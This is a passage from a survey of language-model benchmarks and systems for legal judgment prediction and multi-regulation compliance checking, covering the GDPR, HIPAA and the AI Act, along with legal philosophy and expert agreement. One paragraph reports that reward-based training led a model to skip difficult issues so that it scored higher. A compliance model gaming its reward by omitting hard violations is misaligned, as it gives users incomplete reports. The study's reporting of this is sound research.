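| Lawformer, one defendant | 71.0% | 50.4% | 52.0% |
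| InternLM2, several defendants | 77.7% | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| Lawformer, several defendants | 59.4% | 35.3% | 34.8% |

The formula comes within five percentage points each time. It is only an approximation, because some cases have as many as ten charges and exact match also penalizes predicting charges that don't apply. Still, Lawformer's low accuracy on cases with several charges is about what its detection rate would imply if its errors were independent.

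InternLM2 did much worse without fine-tuning. Given only instructions, it reached 55.4% accuracy with one charge and 37.2% with several. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised these figures to 61.8% and 58.6%, which narrowed the gap from 18.2 points to 3.2. With several charges, the example raised precision by about 20 points and the detection rate by about 9, so much of the benefit came from naming fewer wrong charges. The example may have been unusually helpful, however, because a search program picked the case most similar to the one being judged from the test set itself.

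### Several defendants

Adding defendants lowered InternLM2's accuracy only slightly when a case involved one charge, from 84.6% to 81.4% (or 79.6%, according to another table in the paper). When a case involved several charges, adding defendants lowered it from 80.2% to 56.2%.

A likely reason is that when a case has several charges, the model has to connect each act to a person. If there is only one charge, it can give the same answer for every defendant. In one of the cases, two people ran gambling machines together, and a third contacted them about selling more than 40 such machines. The model had to name the charges against one of the original pair, which were operating a gambling den and illegal business operations. The facts also mention that this defendant paid a bribe of 2,100 yuan, but the judgment lists no bribery charge, so a model that added one would fail the exact-match test.

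Compliance assessments can raise the same problem. If one company builds an AI system and another uses it, the two may have different duties, and a correct list of violations is of little use if it attributes them to the wrong company.

Lyu and colleagues studied this problem with MultiLJP, a dataset of 23,717 cases that each have several defendants. Eight annotators who had passed China's national legal qualification exam labeled the result for each defendant. In 26.8% of the cases, different defendants faced different charges. Most defendants faced only one charge (the average was 1.06), so MultiLJP mainly tests whether a model can tell defendants apart.

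The researchers trained a language model to first identify who had helped whom and which circumstances affected each person's sentence, and then predict the law articles, charges and prison term. The model also made these predictions in reverse order, and the version with higher confidence was kept. This method reached 89.5% accuracy on charges, compared with 81.5% for the same model without the steps. Its macro-F1 was only 70.7%, which suggests that it did worse on rare charges.

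In one case, a defendant argued with someone at an entertainment venue and called over a second defendant, who beat the victim. The court convicted both of "picking quarrels and provoking troubles", a public-order offense. An earlier method, which did not identify how the defendants were related, predicted theft for the first defendant. The stepwise method identified that the second defendant had helped the first, and it predicted the right charge for both.

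Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, tested a newer model on both kinds of complex case. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on written explanations that go from the facts to the law articles, the charge and the sentence. JPO then adds reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards better outputs, in this case for correct predictions and for steps that fit together. The training cases each had one defendant and about one charge. The researchers then tested the model, without further training, on 1,000 cases with several charges and 800 with several defendants:

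| Test cases | Charge F1, fine-tuning only | Charge F1, with JPO |
|---|---|---|
| One defendant, one charge | 0.871 | 0.928 |
| Several charges | 0.774 | 0.836 |
| Several defendants | 0.643 | 0.724 |

JPO improved every score but hardly narrowed the gaps. When cases involved several charges instead of one, scores fell by 0.097 without JPO and 0.092 with it. For cases with several defendants, they fell by 0.228 without JPO and 0.204 with it.

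Part of the drop may come from the cases being unfamiliar rather than difficult, since the model never had to separate one defendant's acts from another's during training. But unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the models in *MultiJustice* had trained on every type of case and four of the five still had lower F1 scores when a single defendant faced several charges.

Kang and colleagues also tested two much larger models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on the simpler cases. Both scored about 0.9 on charges without special training. The researchers do not report either model's scores on the harder cases, so the size of the drop for stronger models is unknown.

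### Disputed issues in civil cases

Civil lawsuits offer another measure of complexity, because a single claim can depend on several disputed issues. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a family that claimed a life insurance payment after an accident. The insurer had to pay only if the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external. To decide whether it was external, the court had to determine whether the insured person choked or died from an existing illness.

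LEGIT is a benchmark built from judgments in Korean civil and administrative cases. It arranges the issues in each case as a tree, with the final decision at the top and each issue branching into the smaller questions on which it depends. A model receives the facts and the claim, and earns up to 10 points: 5 for the correct final decision, 2 for mentioning the issues the court considered, and 3 for resolving them as the court did. GPT-4.1 had the highest average score of the 12 models tested, 5.71 points.

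Lee and colleagues divided their 300 test cases into three equal groups by number of issues. They report that scores for mentioning the issues, resolving them, and reaching the final decision all fell as the number of issues rose. But cases with more issues also tend to involve more facts and more law, so this comparison cannot show how much of the drop came from the number of issues alone.

Errors also spread up the tree. When a model missed all the smaller questions under an issue, or resolved one of them wrongly, it was much more likely to get the issue wrong. In the insurance case, OpenAI's o3 considered the right questions but wrongly concluded, partly because of a paramedic's report, that the person had choked. A smaller model, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, failed to list the three conditions for an insured accident and then analyzed the wrong questions. Because such errors are linked, the independence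 assumption behind pⁿ does not hold.

Training can make models skip difficult issues. Reinforcement learning with LEGIT scores as the reward raised the average score of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 4.02 to 4.77. The model resolved more issues correctly but mentioned fewer of them, probably because a wrong answer on a smaller question harmed the rest of the analysis more than leaving the question out. A compliance model trained this way might write more accurate reports that omit the less obvious violations.

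The pⁿ calculation assumes that the model considers every relevant provision. *LexIssue* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests a similar ability by asking models to list the disputed issues in a lawsuit. It contains 430 Chinese civil cases with an average of three issues each and a maximum of seven. In one case, a buyer blames a defective freezer for losses, while the seller denies that the freezer was defective, that it caused the losses and that the company was at fault. The model has to identify these disputes from each side's statements.

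Even fairly recent models missed or misstated many issues. Without extra help, Gemini-3-Flash achieved an F1 score of 0.701, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.583 and GPT-5.2 0.542. Longer instructions, which defined the types of issue and asked for step-by-step reasoning, lowered GPT-5.2's score to 0.475, while a short list of issues that often arise in similar lawsuits raised it to 0.634.

These scores may understate or overstate the models' ability. Another language model decided whether each answer matched an issue on the experts' list, and it agreed with human experts about 85% of the time. GPT-4o had also reconstructed each side's statements from the court's judgment, because the original documents are rarely public. Xie and colleagues do not break the results down by number of issues, so LexIssue shows that finding issues is hard but not how much harder it gets as their number grows.

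Lawyers miss issues too, so a model's score is easier to interpret alongside a lawyer's. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) compared five models with a lawyer who had one year of experience. The case was about a customer who found insects in a drink at a hotel. The lawyer and the models each read the complaint and the hotel's reply, then wrote a one-page summary that included the issues in dispute. Law students rated the summaries without knowing that a person had written one of them.

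The students rated the lawyer's summary slightly below all five models' summaries and gave Claude 3 the highest score. They were more likely to think a human had written Claude 3's summary (61%) than the lawyer's (27%). But the study used only one lawyer and one fairly simple case, and the students rated each summary as a whole, so a well-written summary could score highly even if it missed an issue. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are also old. The result shows little about how lawyers' accuracy changes as a case becomes more complex.

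### One act under several rules

Criminal cases with several charges often involve separate acts, so they are only indirect evidence about overlapping regulations. In an example from *MultiJustice*, the defendant sold heroin near a hospital and, on another occasion, injured someone in a dispute. The call center's two violations, by contrast, both come from its voice software.

Overlapping rules could be harder for a model than charges based on separate facts. The drug sale and the injury each have their own passage in the facts, and each passage suggests its own charge. At the call center, the model has to identify two regulations from the same few sentences, and it might stop after finding one. Kang and colleagues report a similar weakness, with omitted secondary law articles among the main errors that remained after JPO training.

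Overlapping rules may be easier in other ways, because a single act takes less space to describe than two and the model may not have to work out who did what. The results on criminal charges could therefore overstate or understate how well models find overlapping violations.

The ACE benchmark, introduced in *COMPACT* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the problem, although it uses contracts instead of regulations. The researchers collected 633 contracts and looked for clauses that affect one another, for example by making an exception or setting a conflicting deadline. GPT-4o then wrote scenarios about these groups of clauses. Some describe a breach with a plausible excuse, and others describe proper conduct that looks suspicious. The tested model receives the relevant clauses and decides whether the conduct is compliant, non-compliant or outside their scope.

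In tests by Singh and colleagues, five models scored between 34.5% and 56.8% without special training, and between 73.9% and 78.9% after fine-tuning on similar scenarios. These models have only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and are far from the most capable available, so the results do not support the paper's broad conclusion that combining several clauses is a fundamental challenge for state-of-the-art models.

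The lowest score, from Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning, may have little to do with combining clauses. The model was right 34.5% of the time and had a macro-F1 of 17.5%. A program that always answered "compliant" would also be right 34.5% of the time, because 380 of the 1,100 test scenarios are compliant, and would have a macro-F1 of about 17.1%. The model probably gave the same answer almost every time, which suggests that it had trouble with the task as a whole.

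The researchers also tested the models on ContractNLI, an older benchmark they describe as focused on single clauses. If combining clauses were the main difficulty, the models should have done better there. Three of them did, but the other two did much worse. The two benchmarks also use different kinds of questions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of having several clauses.

ACE's labels are also less reliable for some cases with overlapping requirements. A legal expert checked 50 scenarios and agreed with 46 of the labels. Most of the errors involved ambiguous wording or conflicts between overlapping requirements. When a label is wrong, a model could lose points for a correct answer.

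None of these studies measures how often a leading model finds every violation when one act breaches several regulations. In most of them, the cases themselves change as the number of charges or issues grows, so the cause of a drop in accuracy is hard to identify. A more direct test would keep the facts the same and change only the question. For the call center, the tester could ask about the AI Act's ban in one conversation, about the GDPR's requirement of a legal ground in another, and in a third ask which laws the company broke. If the model answered the two specific questions correctly but named only one violation in the third, this would show that it could apply both rules but failed to apply one without being prompted.

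## How systems find the applicable rules and combine their verdicts

Asking a model about each law separately works only if someone already knows which laws to ask about. Often the system has to find them itself. When regulations overlap, it can miss a provision that applies or apply one that doesn't.

### How search errors reach the verdict

Many systems work in stages. A search finds candidate provisions, a filter removes irrelevant ones, a model compares the rest with the facts, and a final step combines the results.

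A provision that the search misses is usually lost, because the later stages work only with what the search passes on. Suppose a search for rules on consent finds the GDPR's requirement of a legal ground but not the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work. The verdict on the call center would still be "prohibited" because the consent was invalid, so the omission would go unnoticed. If the consent had been valid, the verdict would have been "permitted", which is wrong. If the search misses an exception, the model may report a violation that the exception would have removed.

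A provision that doesn't govern the case can lead to a wrongly reported violation if it gets past both the filter and the model's own check of its conditions. If employees mention illnesses on the recordings, for example, a search might return HIPAA, which mainly covers American health care providers and insurers, not a call center in Lisbon. A model that concentrates on the words "health information" might still report a violation. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study based on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, lists citing irrelevant or nonexistent provisions among the main weaknesses of current models. To address this, the researchers let the model draft its reasons only from provisions that an earlier step had extracted. This makes invented citations less likely, but the model still can't use a provision that the earlier step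 missed.

A system can avoid search errors by testing every rule. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) tests all 36 rules of a lending policy on each of 11 loan applications, which gives 396 results. Several regulations together contain far more rules, and each extra test could raise another false alarm.

### Matching roles to rules

*Privacy Checklist* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) bases its search of HIPAA on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether a transfer of information is acceptable depends on who sends what to whom, about whom and on what terms.

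The researchers first had GPT-4 sort the passages of HIPAA. The model identified 231 rules that permit a transfer and 32 that forbid one, and marked whether each cross-reference supports a rule or makes an exception to it. Two of the researchers and a law student checked the rules.

In the paper's example, a surgeon sends a patient the report on his own operation. HIPAA's rules refer to "covered entities", so a search for "surgeon" could easily miss them. The system therefore extracts the roles from the case and looks them up in a graph of 296 roles, which connects surgeons to health care providers and providers to covered entities. It then retrieves rules for those roles, including one that permits a covered entity to give patients their own information. Next, it prompts the model to judge whether each retrieved rule is relevant. Finally, it gives the model the case and the remaining rules,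 and prompts it to decide whether HIPAA permits the transfer, prohibits it or does not apply.

Li and colleagues describe the last step as testing each rule, but in their published prompt they give the model the selected rules together and ask for one answer. The model has to combine the rules itself, with no fixed method.

The researchers tried two other searches. In one, the model restated the case in legal language and a program looked for rules with similar words. In the other, the model named the rules from memory and a program checked that they existed.

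On 214 real American court cases, the word-matching search raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, from about 78% to 88%. The detailed results show that the search did not help the model find violations:

| Correct answers by Llama-3-8B | Direct prompting | With word-matching search |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted (87 cases) | 64 | 74 |
| Prohibited (20 cases) | 11 | 9 |
| Not applicable (107 cases) | 91 | 105 |

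A difference of two cases could be due to chance. Still, someone using such a system to detect violations would gain little from the ten-point rise in accuracy.

The two researchers and the law student also read GPT-4's answers on the prohibited cases. They attributed more than 20% of the errors in the versions with retrieval to irrelevant rules, which sometimes led the model to make far-fetched arguments that a rule fit the case. A larger share were factual errors, such as relying on facts that the case did not contain. The analysis had no category for rules that the search had missed, so it doesn't show how often these omissions caused a wrong verdict.

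### Training on one rule at a time

A developer can train a model to recognize which rule applies, rather than search the law for each case. Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with synthetic cases in *GOLDCOIN*. They took 309 rules from HIPAA, 269 that permit a transfer and 40 that forbid one, and had GPT-4 write stories around each. They filtered out stories that lacked a sender, a recipient or another key detail, or whose verdict didn't match the original rule, and kept one story per rule.

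They then trained small open models to first list the sender, the recipient and other features of the transfer in each story, next name the relevant rule, and finally answer "permit" or "forbid". For the separate task of deciding whether HIPAA applies, they added 309 real court cases about other privacy matters.

On real cases, the trained models were much better at deciding whether HIPAA applied than whether someone had broken it. Llama2-13B reached 99.5% accuracy on applicability, while training raised its accuracy on violations from 65.4% to 76.6%. But 87 of the 107 HIPAA cases involved permitted conduct, so a program that always answered "permit" would have scored 81.3%, more than any of the four trained models. The models' macro-F1 scores, between 58.6% and 67.0%, were higher than that program's 44.8%, so they had learned something about telling violations from lawful conduct.

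Naming the right rule was even harder. Llama2-13B reached the correct verdict in 82 of the 107 cases but gave the expected rule in only 57, so in at least 25 cases it reached the correct verdict but cited a rule the test counted as wrong. Some of those citations may have been defensible, because a real case often involves several rules.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out the connections between rules, although a case may depend on several at once, and they recommend building future cases from more than one rule. Training on their stories never requires a model to account for a second rule that limits the first. Other research that treats provisions one at a time has the same gap. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), in which language models translated ten EU provisions into formal logic, lists what a single article can lack: definitions from earlier articles,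 exceptions in other articles, and procedural conditions set elsewhere.

### Real and synthetic HIPAA cases

Li, Fan and colleagues tested their Privacy Checklist on both GoldCoin's synthetic cases and the real ones, and asked two postgraduate students with law degrees to compare 50 pairs. The reviewers' percentages in the table exclude ties, and the accuracy figures are averages for five small open models using the word-matching search.

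| | Real cases | Synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 312 words | 187 words |
| Average number of applicable rules | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Judged more complex | 93% | 4% |
| Judged more authentic | 85% | 13% |
| Judged more consistent | 57% | 3% |
| Average accuracy | 78.5% | 91.5% |

The researchers say accuracy was lower on real cases because these have more detailed backgrounds and don't use HIPAA's exact terms, which makes it harder to match the facts to the rules. They also say GPT-4 tended to simplify the synthetic stories to fit its instructions. The comparison can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show how much of the 13-point gap comes from the number of applicable rules.

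The gap on cases that HIPAA covers may be larger than 13 points. Half of the "synthetic" collection consists of 309 cases to which HIPAA does not apply, the same number that GoldCoin took from real court records. If these are the same cases, that half is real, and the difference in accuracy comes mainly from the other half.

### Aligning rules with facts

*GraphCompliance* (Chung, Onizuka and colleagues, 2025) tries to preserve the connections that GoldCoin leaves out. It turns the GDPR into one graph and the case into another, then looks for matches between them.

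To build the graph of rules, a language model separates definitions and other background from passages that require, forbid or permit something. It breaks each of these passages into parts, including who must act, under what conditions and what the law requires. Links connect passages that refer to one another.

The graph of facts consists of short statements, each with a subject, an action and an object. For the call center, one might be "company analyzes voice recordings". The system also labels the people and things in the case with legal terms. It would label the company a "controller", the GDPR's term for an organization that decides why and how to use personal data.

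The system then reaches its verdict in four steps:

1. For each important person or thing in the case, it retrieves the rules that fit best.
2. A language model judges those rules together, and may answer that a rule does not apply or that the facts are insufficient.
3. If the model finds a violation, the system follows the links from that rule and asks whether any connected passage provides an exception. A valid exception changes the verdict to "compliant".
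4. The system combines the results for each article. If any rule in the article is still violated, it reports a violation of that article.

The system checks for exceptions only after the model finds a violation. If the model wrongly relies on a permission, the system does not look for a passage that limits that permission, although the model may still find the violation under another rule.

The researchers tested the system on 300 GDPR scenarios based on enforcement decisions and official guidance. The table shows GPT-4.1's results. The F2 score resembles F1 but gives more weight to the detection rate. The last two columns show the detection rate R and the precision P, calculated from F1 and F2 using 1/R = (5/F2 − 2/F1)/3 and 1/P = 2/F1 − 1/R.

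| Method | F1 | F2 | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR text in the prompt | 44.9% | 39.2% | 36% | 59% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 49.5% | 43.4% | 40% | 65% |
| GraphCompliance | 55.4% | 63.0% | 69% | 46% |

GraphCompliance missed far fewer violations than ordinary retrieval, but a larger share of the violations it reported were wrong. Chung and colleagues report fewer false alarms, however, in the two GDPR chapters they examined separately. For transfers of data outside the EU, GraphCompliance's false-alarm rate was 4.4%, compared with 52.2% for large models without the graphs. That analysis counted a chapter as correctly identified if the system named at least one right article in it, so additional wrong articles in the same chapter did not affect the score.

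The links between rules mattered. When the researchers stopped the system from following cross-references, F1 fell by 9.6 points.

A later version of the system uses a trained classifier as the judge. In a test on the disclosures that Article 13 of the GDPR requires, the classifier missed 44 relevant statements. The search had retrieved at least one matching rule for 43 of them, so most of the misses happened after the search. However, finding the right rule is easier within a single article than across several regulations, so the search may cause more of the misses when laws overlap.

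Retrieving more rules did not always help. The researchers measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On a contract test, the score rose from 0.743 with one candidate rule to 0.793 with three, stayed at 0.793 with ten, and fell to 0.723 with twenty. The contract test contains few positive examples, so these differences are uncertain. On a test that matches EU directives with British legislation, the score reached 0.802 with ten candidates and hardly changed when the system considered every rule.

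### Citing articles for code and for questions

*Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (Zhang, Ran and Tang, 2025) introduced CompliBench, which tests whether models can connect program code to the data protection laws of Brazil, Singapore and Canada. The code comes from public Android projects, including surveillance tools such as AndroidSpyApp.

The benchmark has two tasks. The first is supposed to measure whether a model can locate a violation in a file, a module or a line of code, and the second whether it can name every article that a given piece of code breaks. But the prompts for the first task already include the location, and the model has to name the articles. Both tasks therefore test whether a model can cite the right articles, not whether it can find a violation in a large program.

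Zhang and colleagues combine several measures into scores from 0 to 1 that penalize uneven performance across the three laws. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on both tasks, with 0.34 on the first and 0.40 on the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.06 and 0.39. Gemini's two scores may differ because of how much code the model received or how it had to format its answer. Trouble locating the code can't explain the difference, because the prompt gave the location.

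The researchers limited each question to one of the three laws so that models wouldn't mix them up. This makes the answers easier to score, but it also means models don't have to work out which laws apply. The same model's scores could still differ between laws. On the second task, GPT-4o scored 0.43 for Brazil's law and 0.35 for Singapore's.

More recent systems are much better at finding provisions. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports on a challenge organized by the consulting firm regenold. Five assistants built for regulatory work and three general-purpose systems answered 110 questions about the AI Act. Experts had listed the points each answer should contain and, for most questions, the articles it should cite.

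In the easier version of the test, GPT-5.5 with retrieval covered every required point in 89.4% of its answers and gave 90.5% of the expected references, counting only those correct down to the paragraph. But it also cited nearly one additional provision for each expected one. An additional reference is not necessarily wrong, but a user has to check whether it applies. Pharos Labs' assistant, which had the highest overall score, cited far fewer additional provisions. Only two of the five specialized assistants outperformed all three general-purpose systems overall.

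On the questions they most often got wrong, the systems both omitted requirements and misapplied rules. One question asked when a developer may use sensitive data to detect bias in a high-risk AI system. The AI Act allows this under certain conditions, but the developer must also comply with data protection law. A language model judged each of 16 answers three times and failed them in 36 of the 48 judgments. The researchers list compliance with data protection law as the missing requirement. An assistant that searched only the AI Act's specific conditions could easily leave out the GDPR.

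Another question concerned a contractor that modifies an AI system and uses it under its own brand to run a gas supply. The contractor has duties both as the system's provider and as its user. Pharos Labs' answer mentioned the provider's duties in Article 16 but not the user's duties in Article 26.

A third question was about a company that wanted to use a high-risk system for a new purpose that was not high-risk. The expected answer was that the company did not need to keep logs for that use, but Pharos Labs' assistant applied the duty for high-risk systems and told the company to keep logs for at least six months.

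These were among the hardest questions, so they don't show how often such errors occur. The challenge also tested knowledge of only one regulation, and most questions did not ask for a verdict on a detailed case.

### Combining the verdicts

Even if a system judges every provision correctly, it can still combine the results badly. Suppose the call center changes its consent form so that employees can refuse without any disadvantage, and explains clearly how it uses their recordings. It continues to score their emotions. A system might then reach these verdicts:

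| Provision | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on inferring emotions at work | Prohibited |
| GDPR, requirement of a legal ground | Permitted |
| GDPR, duty to inform employees | Permitted |

The overall answer depends on the combining rule:

| Combining rule | Overall verdict |
|---|---|
| Any breach makes the conduct unlawful | Prohibited |
| The majority of provisions decides | Permitted |
| Priority order with the AI Act first | Prohibited |
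| Priority order with the GDPR first | Permitted |

"Prohibited" is correct, because complying with two provisions does not excuse breaching a third. A majority of provisions should never decide the result. Counting verdicts across provisions differs from having several models vote on the same provision. A priority order is also unsuitable here, because the company can obey both regulations by switching off the emotion scoring.

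The any-breach rule can give the wrong answer if the system has not first removed provisions that do not govern the case. For example, if a telecom company has to report a data breach only under ePrivacy law, a system that also applies the GDPR's notification duty will treat lawful conduct as a violation. The system should therefore apply exceptions and priority rules first, then check only the remaining provisions for breaches.

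The any-breach rule also makes false alarms more damaging to the overall verdict than missed breaches. If a model wrongly reports a breach for 1% of the provisions a company obeys, and its errors are independent, it will find a fully compliant company in breach about 10% of the time when it checks ten provisions and 63% of the time when it checks a hundred. But if a company has broken two provisions and the model has a 15% chance of missing each, it misses both only about 2% of the time, so the overall verdict is usually right even when the list of breaches is incomplete.

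None of the three combining rules can handle a case like Meta's, in which the finding under one law was evidence under another. A system would have to pass the GDPR finding to the model that assesses competition law before combining the verdicts.

### Conflicts between regulations

Privacy Checklist, GoldCoin and GraphCompliance do not resolve conflicts between regulations, and CompliBench does not test for them:

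| System or test | Laws considered together | Treatment of conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Checklist | HIPAA only | Marks exceptions within HIPAA |
| GoldCoin | One rule of HIPAA per training case | Leaves out connections between rules |
| GraphCompliance | GDPR only | Checks exceptions within the GDPR |
| CompliBench | One of three national laws at a time | Keeps the laws apart |

Li, Fan and colleagues suggest that a future version of their checklist could cover more laws and help legal scholars find conflicts between US state and federal law. Chung and colleagues leave testing across regulations to future work, partly because detailed records of violations are scarce and often confidential.

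*Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers evaluated GraphCompliance and several similar systems on single policies, and extends the approach to questions that span three policy frameworks. This is a step toward handling overlap, but it does not determine which requirement prevails when a company can't meet them all.

When one law requires what another forbids, a compliance system that can't resolve the conflict could at least report it and send both provisions to a lawyer, instead of choosing between "permitted" and "prohibited". The loan-checking system similarly has separate outcomes for missing information, which it used in 25 of its 396 checks, and for cases that need manual review, which it used in 2.

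## Unclear rules and disagreement among legal experts

Two lawyers may read the same provision and facts and reach different verdicts, so sending a difficult case to a lawyer does not always resolve it. A tester scoring a model on such a case has to decide whether the case can have a reference label and, if so, what it should be.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and open texture

The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work has an exception for "safety reasons". That phrase can be unclear in several ways.

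A phrase is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. "Safety" might mean only protecting people from injury, or it might include protecting property from theft, as the German word *Sicherheit* can. A shop that analyzes cashiers' voices for signs of theft could use the exception under the broad meaning but not the narrow one. The European Commission's guidelines adopt the narrow meaning, but they do not bind courts.

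A phrase is vague if it has one agreed meaning but no sharp boundary. If safety means protecting people from injury, software that detects panic in a crane operator's voice clearly qualifies, and software that scores a receptionist's cheerfulness clearly does not. Software that detects irritation in bus drivers is harder to place, because the phrase sets no threshold for how likely or serious an injury has to be.

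Open texture is the possibility that a new kind of case will make a phrase that seemed clear unclear. Suppose a court rules that monitoring drivers for panic serves safety. A company later hires people to steer self-driving trucks remotely from an office, for a few seconds at a time. The court never considered that job, so lawyers could disagree about whether the ruling covers these workers.

A definition can remove an ambiguity, and a numerical threshold can reduce vagueness. Neither removes open texture, because lawmakers cannot write rules for cases they have not thought of. When a model applies an unclear phrase, its answer should include the meaning it used, because readers cannot tell this from the word "permitted" alone.

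### Hart and Dworkin on borderline cases

Legal philosophers disagree about whether a borderline case has a correct answer before a court decides it. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought it may not. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is debatable whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic alone cannot decide a case in the penumbra, because someone first has to decide whether, for example, a toy car counts as a vehicle.

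Hart developed the argument in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided how to balance their aims in the cases they miss. They banned cars to keep the park quiet, but they never considered whether to give up some of that quiet so that children could drive electric toy cars. A judge who faces this case should compare the toy car with the plain cases and consider the rule's purpose, but in the end has to use discretion, because the rule does not determine the answer.

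Hart took the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used it for the potential vagueness of words in extreme hypothetical cases. According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, however, Hart mainly used it to explain why officials should apply rules in a way that leaves room for discretion.

H. L. A. Hart did not think law is whatever courts decide. He compared a court to the official scorer in a game, whose decision is final even when the scorer has misapplied the scoring rule. A supreme court's ruling likewise ends the dispute, but the court can still be wrong if the rule was clear.

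The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that words alone settle even a rule's core cases. Schauer (2008) discusses Fuller's example of a working military truck displayed in the park as a war memorial. In ordinary speech the truck is a vehicle, but Fuller argued that one must consider the rule's purpose to tell whether the rule covers it. If he was right, a model that only matches facts to a rule's wording can go wrong even in cases that look easy.

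Ronald Dworkin rejected Hart's account of discretion. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) accepted that judges have to use judgment and that some of them have the final say, but denied that this frees them from legal standards. He argued that the law contains principles as well as rules. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a man who murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The rules on wills did not exclude murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. In Dworkin's view, when no rule settles a case, a judge still has to follow the principles that best justify the law, and those principles favor one answer.

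In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) argued that hard cases have right answers. His logical argument is that a contract is either valid or not, so one of the two answers must be true. A follower of Hart can reply that "the law does not make this contract valid" differs from "the law makes this contract invalid", and that the law may leave the matter open until a judge decides. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (2024) describes the logical argument as only a preliminary step in Dworkin's case. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not identify the right answer.

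Disagreement among experts cannot decide between the two views. Dworkin expected able lawyers to disagree about which answer is right, and *Are there any rules?* argues, against him, that deep controversy is also compatible with seeing law as a system of rules. For a tester, however, the views have different consequences:

| Situation | On Hart's view | On Dworkin's view |
|---|---|---|
| Experts split two to one on a case in the penumbra | Neither verdict is correct yet, so the label should be "unsettled" | One verdict is correct, and the majority may have missed it |
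| A court then decides the case | The ruling supplies a label for later cases, but not for answers given earlier | The ruling is authoritative, but the court may have made a mistake |
| A model disagrees with the majority | This is not an error if the law left the choice open | The model may be right, so its reasons matter |

On both views, a majority vote among experts shows what most of them think, which is not the same as what the law requires. A test that keeps every expert's answer preserves more information than one that keeps only the majority answer.

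Judges' own approaches to interpretation affect their answers. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 110 US Supreme Court cases in which the majority and the dissent gave opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question. The researchers gave ten models the facts and the question, without identifying a judge. The models matched the majority's answer in 90.9% of cases, probably because they had memorized many of the rulings.

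The researchers then gave the models a profile of one judge's approach, drawn from that judge's earlier opinions. It covered, for example, whether the judge favors a law's text or its purpose. Prediction accuracy rose from 9.1% to 40.6% for judges who wrote dissents but fell from 90.9% to 82.9% for judges who wrote majority opinions. The profile included a question close to political ideology, but most of the overall improvement remained without it. If a reference label were based only on the majority opinion, the dissenters' answer would simply be marked wrong.

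### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count how often two experts give the same answer. This can be misleading if nearly all cases have the same answer, because the experts would then often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two lawyers judge two sets of 100 cases and disagree on 10 cases in each set. Each lawyer answers "prohibited" in half of those 10.

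| | Mixed cases | Mostly prohibited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer "prohibited" | 45 | 90 |
| Both answer "permitted" | 45 | 0 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the second set, each lawyer answered "prohibited" 95% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would agree in 90.5% of cases (90.25% on "prohibited" and 0.25% on "permitted"). The lawyers agreed slightly less often. They never both answered "permitted", so their answers provide no evidence that they can consistently recognize lawful conduct.

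Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more people. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of people, and it can treat scores of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than scores of 4 and 5. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

### How closely models match experts on the AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used these statistics to compare people and models. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 120 excerpts from technical documents about fictional high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Each excerpt concerned one article of the AI Act. Three people from a group of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers scored each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

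Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, so the experts disagreed about 35% as much as chance would predict. The researchers call this moderate agreement and consider it too low to support strong conclusions. They attribute the disagreement partly to how new the AI Act was, since courts had not yet interpreted it and it still lacked technical standards.

Some of the disagreement came from the annotators rather than the documents, as one tended to give low scores and another high ones. Without those two annotators' scores, alpha would have been 0.786, but the researchers kept them in the analysis. The experts disagreed most about risk management in a credit-scoring system, which one scored 1 and the other two scored 5.

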